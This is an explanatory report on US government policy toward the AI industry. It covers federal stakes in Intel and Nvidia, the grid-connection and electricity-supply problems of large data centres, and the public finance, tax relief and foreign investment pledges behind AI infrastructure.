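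The Commerce Department owns nearly a tenth of Intel and must normally support the company's board. The White House influenced Nvidia's choice of chief executive without owning any shares in the company. Nvidia depends on the government for export licences, and its directors needed the government's reassurance about Huang.

Trump then discussed taking a government stake in Nvidia as well. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said he "would have loved it" but was worried about being sued. The next day he told the New York Post that it was probably not too late. Unnamed White House officials later told Semafor that people should take his comments seriously, although the administration had not raised the idea with Nvidia or decided on the stake's size.

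The Intel deal would be hard to repeat with Nvidia, because the government has no large unpaid grants to Nvidia that it could convert into shares. At Nvidia's closing price on 23 November, a 9.9% stake would cost about $400 billion. The administration would have to get that money from Congress or persuade Nvidia to issue shares in return for something else.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a government stake in Nvidia in August 2025 because he thought the company did not need financial support (Reuters, *US not eyeing stake in Nvidia, Treasury Secretary Bessent says*, 2025). *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) presented his opposition as current. Bessent's public criticism in November 2026 concerned Nvidia's compliance with export law. He called for a "dramatic shakeup" at the company and said regulators would have removed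 many of its executives if it were a bank (Business Today, *Bessent demands 'dramatic shakeup' at Nvidia*).

Trump holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, which complicates the idea further. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently and denies that his support for Huang was a conflict of interest.

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that he also said he did not believe Trump wanted anything in return for helping him. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public, investors and the government. Nvidia said his testimony had made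 clear that it complied with export law.

The hearing did not settle Huang's position or the question of a federal stake. The committee voted to subpoena Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Senators from both parties also signalled that they would subpoena Nvidia's directors, who might then have to explain under oath why they reinstated Huang.

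### Why the United States still depends on TSMC

The government's stake did not give Intel new customers for its factories. Days after the deal, the credit agency Fitch judged that the investment would improve Intel's access to cash but do little about weak demand for its chips, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*. Nvidia and AMD still rely on TSMC to make their most advanced AI chips.

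Changing manufacturers is slow. Engineers design an advanced chip around one foundry's process, including the size and spacing of its transistors. To move the chip to Intel, they would have to redesign much of it and test the new version, and Intel would have to show it could produce the chip in volume with few defects. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel in September 2025, and the two companies agreed to develop processors together, but the agreement did not commit Nvidia to using Intel's factories for its AI chips.

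TSMC is moving some production to the United States. Its first Arizona factory began making chips in volume in late 2024, and by October 2025 it had produced a wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. TSMC planned to start production at a second, more advanced factory in 2027 and was building a third. Its $165 billion plan for Arizona includes six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. Packaging was still a weak point in 2025 because Blackwell wafers made in Arizona had to go to Taiwan for their chips to be joined with memory.

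The US and Taiwanese governments agreed on terms in January 2026 that encourage more of this investment. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI projects, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion. The United States agreed to limit its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. While a Taiwanese company builds a chip factory in the US, it can import up to two and a half times the factory's planned output without paying chip tariffs.

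TSMC's production in Arizona would protect American buyers if China blockaded Taiwan, and US officials could give defence orders priority there under the Defense Production Act. But it also increases US reliance on TSMC as a company. The Arizona factories use processes that TSMC developed in Taiwan, and they compete for the customers Intel needs.

Japan is trying to create a new manufacturer instead. Toyota, Sony and six other companies founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, among the most advanced available, with technology from IBM. The company planned to begin mass production in Hokkaido in 2027. By late 2025 the Japanese government had planned about ¥2.9 trillion (roughly $19 billion) of support, including share purchases, and wanted a golden share that would let it block decisions that could harm the national interest. The planned support was about twice what the US put into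 its Intel shares, and Rapidus has yet to prove it can manufacture in volume. Like Intel, it will have to persuade chip designers to leave TSMC.

### The case for and against public shareholding

Supporters argue that taxpayers should share in the profits when public money helps a company. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, defended the stakes on those grounds. Intel is the best example, because the government would otherwise have paid the same grants without receiving shares. In October, the government's stake was worth about $32 billion more than those grants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed a similar arrangement for his company, with a 5% public stake.

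The Intel gain is weak evidence that officials choose investments well. One company's rally accounts for much of the portfolio's profit, and the price could fall again before the government sells. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the portfolio has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer. Part of the gain came at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, because the government received new shares at a discount.

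The other main argument for the stakes is secure supply. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, found that government stakes could reduce the risk of disruption to supplies of metals and technology components, but it also warned of apparent cronyism and poor company performance. At Intel, the cash may have helped keep an American manufacturer in business. But the shares did not pay for any additional factories, and the government gave up the milestones that tied its money to construction.

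The most serious objection is that the regulator now profits from the companies it regulates. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares this to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The Commerce Department owns Intel shares and also decides whether Intel's competitors, Nvidia and AMD, can export their chips. Refusing AMD a licence could increase the value of the department's investment. Intel's voting terms do not remove this conflict, because they restrict the department only as a shareholder. A stake in Nvidia would create a different conflict, since the government would profit from the sales to China that it is supposed to restrict.

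The legal basis for the stakes is also uncertain. Congress did not vote on the Intel deal, though it had approved the 2008 bank rescues before the government took shares in the banks. Intel warned investors that Congress or a court could later find the transaction unauthorised or void. It also warned that having the US government as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws, at a time when 76% of its revenue came from outside the US.

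Critics also say the government has no plan for selling its stakes. Gary Hufbauer, an economist at the Peterson Institute, argued after the Intel deal that governments tend to give more support to struggling companies once they have invested in them. The Treasury did sell its stake in General Motors, taking a majority in 2009 and selling all its shares by the end of 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion. But that was a temporary rescue, while Klaassen argues that the recent stakes are bids for control. The administration has not set a point at which it would sell its Intel stake.

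Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January. Some have already requested documents about federal stakes in mining companies, and they want safeguards to stop those investments from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions. DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes in 2027. Warren will chair the Senate Banking Committee, which will give her more power to call witnesses from Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Democrats could refuse to fund new stakes, but a law forcing the government to sell its Intel shares would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

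## Electricity supply and grid connection for data centres

A large American data centre can wait years for the approval and equipment it needs to connect to the electricity grid. The federal government has been trying to shorten that wait since 2025, but it controls only part of the process because states regulate local utilities and private companies own most of the wires and power plants.

### How much electricity data centres use

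A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) around the clock uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about as much as 800,000 American homes. Real sites use somewhat less because their machines seldom all run at full power.

In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity. The United States accounted for about 45% of that, around 185 TWh. A 1-gigawatt site running at full load for a year would use about 2% of the world data-centre total and nearly 5% of the US total. The agency expected the world's data centres to use about 945 TWh by 2030.

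Sites of this size are much larger than earlier data centres. A Harvard-led study, cited in The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), estimated that 403 of the largest US data centres used about 82 TWh in a year. They averaged about 23 megawatts (MW) each, so a 1-gigawatt site would use as much power as 43 of them. In Abilene, Texas, Oracle had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings on a Stargate campus by September 2026. The research group Epoch AI puts their capacity at 618 MW, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026).

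New demand is also concentrated in a few regions. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, runs the network for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. In 2025 it forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and that data centres would account for 30 GW of the increase.

### From application to connection

Suppose a developer wants 1 GW for a site in Ohio. It secures the land and applies to the local utility, which owns the wires. The utility and PJM then simulate the network with the new site attached to see which lines would overload and whether the grid would stay stable if the whole site suddenly stopped drawing power. A data centre can drop off the grid this way when its protective equipment detects a fault and switches to batteries. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in northern Virginia disconnected at once after a fault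 on a power line.

The studies list the required upgrades and their cost. The developer signs a contract, posts money as security and waits while the utility builds lines and substations. The utility then connects the buildings in stages.

Several things can delay the site's power supply. PJM's studies take about two years, according to *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*, a Reuters article in The Business Times. A large transformer, which changes the voltage between the transmission lines and the site, can take another two to four years to arrive, and a long new line can take a decade. Even with the wires in place, the region may not have enough power plants to serve the site when demand peaks.

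Speculative applications lengthen the wait for a grid connection. Developers often request power for the same project in several places and build in whichever offers it first, but engineers have to study every request.

On 16 November 2026 PJM asked federal regulators to let it study new power plants and large customers together in a single 12-month process. Applications would open in late November 2027, so the first results would arrive around the end of 2028. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, had warned in October that combining the studies could cause longer delays.

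Some companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. Chevron, for example, is developing a gas plant to supply a Microsoft data centre without using the grid. The project instead depends on gas turbines, a pipeline and a state air permit.

### The federal attempt at a national rule

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets, to consider national rules for connecting large customers to the grid. The proposal, described in FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*, generally covered customers using more than 20 MW. FERC asked whether customers that agreed to cut their use when electricity was short should get faster connection studies, perhaps within 60 days, and whether large customers should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need.

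On 18 June 2026 FERC issued separate orders to six regional grid operators instead of a national rule, telling each to defend its existing rules or propose better ones. Regional orders can produce changes with less exposure to lawsuits than a national rule, according to Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026). FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to address its concerns (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

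All six grid operators had filed proposals by the end of November, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares them. PJM would let a data centre connect sooner if it could reduce its demand within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second. New England's operator would require customers that want guaranteed service to bring new power supply.

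The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, would limit other customers' contribution to upgrades at each connection point to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower. If a 1-gigawatt site needed $300 million of upgrades at one connection point, other customers would cover at most $25 million and the site would owe the remaining $275 million, over as long as 40 years.

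These proposals could give large customers faster service, but states would still decide where a data centre goes and what its local utility charges. On 9 October FERC approved a register of customers that use 50 MW or more, but rejected a plan to let PJM cut off new ones first in an emergency if they had not arranged enough power supply. FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority over retail customers, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. Commissioner David Rosner thought non-critical data centres should lose power before ordinary customers, but said state regulators must set those rules, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

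### PJM's emergency purchase of power

PJM normally secures enough generating capacity through auctions. It pays power plant owners to have their plants available in a future year, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. In July 2026, its auction for the year starting in June 2028 hit the price cap of $325 per megawatt per day and still fell 6,831 MW short of the reliability target, according to PJM Interconnection's *PJM Capacity Auction Procures 138,318 MW of Generation Resources* (2026). The previous auction also fell short. Such a shortfall makes blackouts more likely, but not certain.

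In January, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked for a special auction by September, according to Mondaq's *PJM Takes A Step Forward In Dealing With Capacity Shortfall* (2026). PJM designed one that would offer suppliers contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. Covering the whole shortfall at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

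FERC accepted much of the design on 29 September, the day before bidding was due to open, but suspended the purchase for five months. It doubted that PJM would charge the areas whose data centres had caused the shortage, and questioned rules on collateral and on utilities that leave PJM, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026).

A month later, PJM filed a revised plan to open bidding on 1 March 2027, publish results on 10 May and divide the cost according to each area's growth in large customers (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026). FERC must approve the changes first.

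The purchase may also be much smaller than PJM first planned. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at Jefferies said it could fall to 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers. Some of the expected demand was probably speculative. The new method of dividing costs also gives utilities a reason to keep their forecasts low, since an area that reports less growth pays less. If the forecasts are now too low, PJM will buy too little. The new plants may also come too late, because they have until the 2032/33 delivery year to start operating, four years after the shortage the purchase is meant to fill.

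### Permits and federal land

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on 23 July 2025. It directs agencies to exempt more qualifying data centre projects from full environmental review, simplify permits for building near wetlands and streams, and make federal land available. A project can qualify if it adds more than 100 MW of demand or its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The order also covers the power plants, lines and substations that serve a data centre.

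The order helps most where a project needs a federal permit or federal land. A data centre on private farmland may need neither, and the order cannot shorten PJM's studies or override a county's planning decision.

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Several already have strong grid connections because they once made nuclear material. Private companies would pay for the buildings. As landlord, the department can set lease conditions, which gives it more influence than it has over an ordinary commercial campus. A campus that draws power from the surrounding grid would still have to go through the local utility's studies.

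### Emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run, or utilities to connect and share power, during an emergency. In April 2025 Trump told the energy department to issue such orders faster, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Chris Wright, the energy secretary, has used these orders to keep old plants open and to call on customers' back-up generators.

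The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two oil- and gas-fired units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania were due to close on 31 May 2025. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered all three to stay available and renewed the orders in August (POWER, *Federal Grid Interventions Enter a Second Phase as DOE Extends Emergency Orders*, 2025). Together they can supply about 2,200 MW, enough for two very large data centres. Campbell's owner put the net cost of running the plant at $80 million by the end of September. Electricity customers across much of the Midwest have to cover that cost.

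In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down one of the Energy Department's emergency orders that kept a Michigan coal plant open. The court found that the department had exceeded its authority and called the law behind the order "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to Hayek (2026) in *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October*. The ruling makes it harder to meet growing demand over the long term with repeated emergency orders.

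Orders about back-up generators last only days. Data centres keep these generators, which mostly burn diesel, in case the grid fails, and the Energy Department estimates that 35 GW of them sit unused nationwide. Wright let the Texas grid operator call on them during a winter storm in January 2026. That order exempted hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment plants and defence facilities, according to Fox 4's *Texas winter storm* (2026). PJM received similar authority in June. The Southwest Power Pool received it in July, according to T&D World's *DOE Issues Emergency Order to Bolster Southwest Power Pool Reliability* (2026).

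Order 202-26-50 for PJM ran from 13 to 16 October. Unusually warm weather had raised demand while many plants were shut for maintenance, and PJM expected almost 62 GW of generation to be out of service. The order required PJM to run specified power plants and allowed it to call on back-up generators just before or during a level 3 emergency, the most serious kind, when supply can no longer meet demand.

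Under an order of this kind, large customers take less from the grid when power is scarce. The plan that FERC rejected three days before the department issued the order would have had a similar effect. But an order lasts for days and leaves the data centre running on the operator's own fuel, and its customers may not notice any change.

### Transformers and foreign equipment

In April 2026 Trump also used the Defense Production Act, a national defence law, to address shortages of grid equipment. His determination made manufacturers of transformers and other grid equipment eligible for financial support under the Act. Boudreau (2026) reports in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* that by October the Energy Department was using money from the Act to get more capacity out of the existing grid as an earlier infrastructure grant ran out.

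In September Trump changed which officials can use the Defense Production Act's energy powers. The energy secretary previously held authority over all forms of energy, but the interior secretary can now act independently on energy within the Interior Department's area of responsibility. The interior, commerce and energy secretaries can each use the power to prioritise contracts and allocate materials. Disputes between Interior and Energy go first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body. According to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), the change did not itself allocate anything.

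On 26 August Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid. Law firms cite the order under different numbers because the government published it under two. It is 14420 in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), but Executive Order 14421 in the official text, the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

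The order prohibits buying, importing or installing foreign equipment only if the energy secretary finds both a link to a covered foreign entity and a serious risk, such as sabotage or a cut in supply. China is covered because it is under a US arms embargo, and the secretary can add others. The equipment includes transformers, batteries, back-up generators and the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The secretary can approve trusted suppliers in advance.

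Wright has until 24 December to publish any rules he considers necessary. The order calls for rules that implement it, "as needed", although some accounts describe these as draft rules. According to National Law Review (2026), the department began by asking for public comments in September, including on how to treat equipment that an American factory assembles from foreign parts.

The order could delay data centres before it makes the grid safer. It covers uninterruptible power supplies (battery systems that keep computers running when the grid fails) if they support critical infrastructure. Designating AI data centres as critical infrastructure could therefore expose more of their equipment to federal review. The order also lets the secretary require the removal of equipment already in service. In National Law Review (2026), a law firm questions whether emergency powers over foreign property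 extend to machines that an American utility owns outright. Trump issued a similar order in 2020, but it led to only one significant restriction, which the Biden administration revoked.

Estimates of China's share of this equipment conflict, probably because they count different goods. China supplied around 70% of US lithium-ion battery imports in 2024. Its share of large power transformers was much smaller, and countries such as Mexico and South Korea supplied more of them. Customs figures record where a product was made, not who owns the factory, so they don't attribute to China the output of Chinese-owned plants in third countries, which the order can cover.

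### The Texas pause and local opposition

States have the clearest power to stop a data centre, and Texas used it in August 2026. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state, largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. Developers had asked ERCOT to connect more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres. Together the projects would draw 474 GW, around five times the grid's record peak demand.

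On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and ERCOT to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The same day, ERCOT paused its first group study of large customers and stopped giving final approval to switch on data centres of 75 MW or more. Policy experts doubted that the audit would limit growth much, because it lacked key details (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics even as Gov. Abbott, industry leaders tout*). On 21 September Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits.

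National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that only the permit pause had publicly ended by early December. The state's environmental agency resumed normal reviews by 16 November, and the first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* describes the audit as complete, but ERCOT had only finished gathering information on community impacts. Its reports were due on 10 December, and the utility regulator was to discuss them a week later. A company could therefore get permission to build without knowing when it could connect to the grid.

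In September, ERCOT provisionally gave 204 projects, totalling 66.4 GW, the highest status in its first group study of connection requests. It put another 158, totalling 127.9 GW, in a second tier and excluded 373. The top group alone would add demand equal to more than two-thirds of the state's record, so weak applications explain only part of the problem.

Senate Bill 6, a state law passed in 2025, already requires developers to show that they control their site, disclose duplicate requests in Texas, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept disconnection during an emergency. The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January and has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators agree on stricter rules.

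Utilities can delay a project even where the state supports it, because a site cannot connect until they finish the connection studies and build the equipment it needs. Local governments can refuse planning permission, annexation or water. In August 2025, for example, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre. Annexation would have given the site access to city water. The developer changed the cooling system and pursued the project outside the city limits.

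Local opposition affects where companies build more than whether they build. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks such opposition, counted $64 billion of US projects that opponents had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Delays made up most of the total. Protests in Cameron County did not prevent SpaceX from getting its permit, and a developer that loses in one county can often apply in the next.

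### Who pays

Data centres can raise other customers' bills by increasing the price of scarce generating capacity and by requiring new power plants and lines. They can also lower bills, because a large new customer helps pay for the existing network. The result depends mainly on how much spare capacity the region has and how regulators divide the costs.

*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's research agency, examines how data centres affect electricity costs in the state that has the most of them. The agency's consultants modelled Virginia's power system with different amounts of data-centre growth. They estimated that a typical Dominion Energy household could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation, for generation and transmission. The agency found that data centres were paying their fair share under the rates in force at the time, but bills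 could still rise because new plants and lines would cost more than existing ones and utilities spread much of that cost across all customers. The estimate covers 16 years, so it depends heavily on how many of the planned data centres companies build.

PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the results of the capacity auction for the year from June 2025 after removing both existing data-centre demand and demand that PJM had forecast but that did not yet exist. The cost fell from $14.7 billion to about $5.3 billion, so the monitor attributed roughly $9.3 billion to data centres. That is about $139 for each person in the region, although businesses pay a large part of it. The calculation assumes that power companies would have offered the same plants at the same prices without the extra demand. Some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts, which protect their customers from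 auction prices.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that, from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in US states where demand had grown faster. This is consistent with the market monitor's result if most of those states had spare capacity, which PJM no longer has.

State regulators can require data centres to bear more of the risk. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered large new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests to the utility then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many developers had asked for power they were not prepared to pay for.

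The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge makes a similar promise, but it is voluntary and does not change anyone's electricity rates. Companies that sign it agree to protect other customers from price increases caused by large users and the infrastructure they need. Several utilities in the PJM region have signed, including Dominion, Exelon and American Electric Power (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*). On 7 October the Energy Department cited the pledge when it urged FERC to make PJM charge data centres for the emergency purchase, but the obligation to pay would come from FERC's decision and the rates that state regulators then approve.

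## Public finance for data centres and AI companies

Electricity customers help pay for the power lines and plants that data centres need, but private investors pay for nearly all of the buildings and the machines inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the October forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta and gets $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January forecasts.

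The US government's direct investments are small by comparison. Mint reports that the Council on Foreign Relations puts all federal equity deals since January 2025 at about $30 billion. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $30 billion about every 13 days.

Little of that $30 billion is for AI. The Intel stake accounts for $8.9 billion, and many other deals are in minerals, including $2.15 billion for Korea Zinc. The government has also not yet paid out all of the money. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 22 of its 41 companies as still at the announcement stage. The private figure is also too broad because it includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres abroad. But even if only half of it went on American AI infrastructure, the companies would still be spending 12 times as much in one year as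 the government has committed in nearly two.

### Borrowing to build

The four companies used to pay for their data centres comfortably out of earnings. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations brought in $498 billion and they spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, according to the Turkish market report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In the same months of 2025, they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in that period, but have since stopped.

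By the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were together spending about $45 billion more than their operations earned. Only Microsoft still had surplus cash, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Borrowing covers part of the difference. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of highly rated bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

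Insurers, pension funds and bond funds are the usual buyers of such bonds, so many households own a little AI debt without having chosen it. Banks and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, hold much of the remaining debt. Their loans are harder to trace because the borrower is often a separate company that exists only to own one data centre.

In October 2025 funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of a joint venture that owns Meta's campus in Louisiana, and Meta kept 20%. The venture raised about $27 billion, mostly by selling bonds, and the asset manager PIMCO bought the largest share. The bonds are the venture's debt, so they do not count as Meta's own borrowing. Meta still carries some of the risk, because it rents the campus and has promised to cover part of any fall in the site's value if it leaves early.

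The federal government does not guarantee any of these bonds. If a data centre fails to earn its rent, the shareholders and lenders bear the first losses.

### Tax and tariff relief

More government support comes through the tax system, where it is harder to see. A July 2025 law permanently allows American businesses to deduct the full cost of eligible equipment from taxable profit in the first year instead of over several years. Skipper (2026) argues in *Follow the Money* that this lowers the cost of capital and speeds up private investment.

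Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers and pays federal tax at 21%. Deducting the full price reduces its tax by $210 million, whether it takes the deduction at once or over five years. If it deducts a fifth each year, beginning now, it saves $42 million a year. At a discount rate of 8%, meaning that $1.08 next year is worth $1 today, those five savings are worth $42 million, $38.9 million, $36 million, $33.3 million and $30.9 million today, or about $181 million in total. Taking the whole deduction at once is worth about $29 million more, or 2.9% of the price of the servers.

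The effect on cash is much bigger at first. The company pays $168 million less tax in the first year than it would under the five-year schedule, and then $42 million more in each of the next four. In effect, the government gives the company an interest-free loan. Only a company with taxable profits can benefit straight away, so the rule helps Microsoft more than a frontier developer that is losing money.

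If all of the four companies' 2026 spending qualified, the benefit would be worth about $21 billion. The real figure is lower because buildings generally do not qualify, some of the equipment is abroad, and the earlier rules already let companies deduct more in the first years than an even five-year schedule would. Even so, one year of faster deductions could be worth a large fraction of what the federal government has put into all its equity deals, and the Treasury gets no shares in return.

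State tax relief can be worth more than the federal deduction. Texas exempts equipment in qualifying data centres from its 6.25% state sales tax, which saves the buyer $62.5 million on $1 billion of servers. Virginia's similar exemption cost the state $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to its legislature's research agency.

The exemption of American data centres from the 25% chip tariff is worth even more on paper, at $250 million on a $1 billion order. Whether this is a subsidy depends on the comparison. Data-centre companies gain an advantage over importers who pay the tariff, but they are no better off than before it existed.

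### Loans, guarantees and promised sales

Public lending for data centres mostly goes to the power companies that supply them. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the plant's output for 20 years, which gives Constellation a reliable income from which to repay the loan. If the project fails, the department could lose money, while Microsoft would lose a source of power.

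In February 2026 the department announced a much larger package, $26.5 billion of loans for Southern Company's utilities in Georgia and Alabama. Data centres are a major reason Georgia needs more power plants. The department said the cheaper borrowing would save the utilities' customers more than $7 billion. That saving is a better measure of the subsidy than the size of the loans, because the utilities must repay the loans.

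A loan guarantee can provide similar help without the government lending anything. If a developer would pay 8% interest on a $1 billion loan but only 5% with a federal guarantee, the guarantee saves it $30 million a year. The guarantee may cost taxpayers nothing for a decade and then cost them most of the $1 billion if the borrower defaults. Budget officials try to estimate the expected loss, which is difficult for data centres because nobody knows what five-year-old AI chips will be worth.

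### What the government paid for Stargate

Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American AI infrastructure by 2029, is the best-known case of people mistaking a government announcement for government funding. The heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, with Trump beside them. Trump offered emergency declarations to speed up the supply of power, but the plan included no federal money.

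Four investors in Stargate were to provide about $52 billion of the planned $500 billion, with the rest to come from lenders and other investors. OpenAI and SoftBank were each to put in about $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, about $7 billion each. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that the venture had not yet raised money for the $500 billion plan.

The construction went ahead through separate deals. At Abilene in Texas, a joint venture that includes Blue Owl and the developer Crusoe owns the buildings and borrows from banks such as JPMorgan Chase. Oracle leases the site and supplies computing to OpenAI. Public support for Abilene came more from city and state tax breaks, including a waiver of most of the local property tax, than from the president who announced the plan.

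In September 2025 OpenAI named five more American sites, bringing Stargate's planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts. A year later, Abilene had 618 megawatts, about 6% of the 10 gigawatts the partners originally promised. Stargate is being built but is well short of its advertised size, and how much more the companies build will depend on how much they can borrow.

### OpenAI's requests in 2025

OpenAI asked the US government for financial help in a letter to the White House science office on 27 October 2025. It proposed extending the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress created for chip factories, to AI data centres, server makers and manufacturers of grid equipment such as transformers. It also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the AI supply chain.

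The tax credit would have been worth far more than the immediate deduction. It repays 35% of an eligible investment, so a company that spent $1 billion would get $350 million, about 12 times the $29 million it would gain from the deduction. A company with no profits can claim the credit as a cash payment, which would have mattered to a business like OpenAI that was spending much more than it earned.

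At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said banks, private equity and perhaps government could help finance the company's chips. Asked what government could add, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

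David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, but acknowledged that it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

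Altman's distinction between data centres and factories is accurate, but OpenAI could still benefit from public support for factories. Cheaper finance for a factory can lower the price of the chips it makes, and OpenAI would be among the largest buyers. Under the October proposals, the public would have carried part of the risk further up the supply chain, where covering a failure would look less like a rescue of OpenAI.

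### Investment pledges from Japan and South Korea

Other governments have agreed to finance some of the American projects. In 2025 Japan promised $550 billion and South Korea $350 billion in exchange for lower US tariffs, including a rate of 15% on their cars. The money is meant for industries that the US considers strategic, including energy, chips and AI.

Under a memorandum of 4 September 2025, the US president chooses the projects that Japan will finance, on the recommendation of a committee that the commerce secretary chairs. The committee has to consult Japanese officials first. Japan then has 45 business days to provide the money. It can refuse, but the United States may raise tariffs in response.

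That threat weakened in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. But his tariffs on cars, Japan's most valuable export to the United States, rest on a different law.

Most of the Japanese money will be loans and loan guarantees from two state bodies, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation and Nippon Export and Investment Insurance. Japanese officials expected only 1% or 2% to be equity. The two governments will divide a project's available cash equally until Japan has received an agreed amount, based on what it lent plus interest. After that, the US will get 90%.

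If a project earns too little to repay its loans, the Japanese lenders bear the loss, and the memorandum does not oblige the US Treasury to compensate them. The US government therefore chooses the projects and shares in the profits, while Japan's public finances carry most of the risk. American officials contribute by, for instance, arranging land, permits and buyers for a plant's output.

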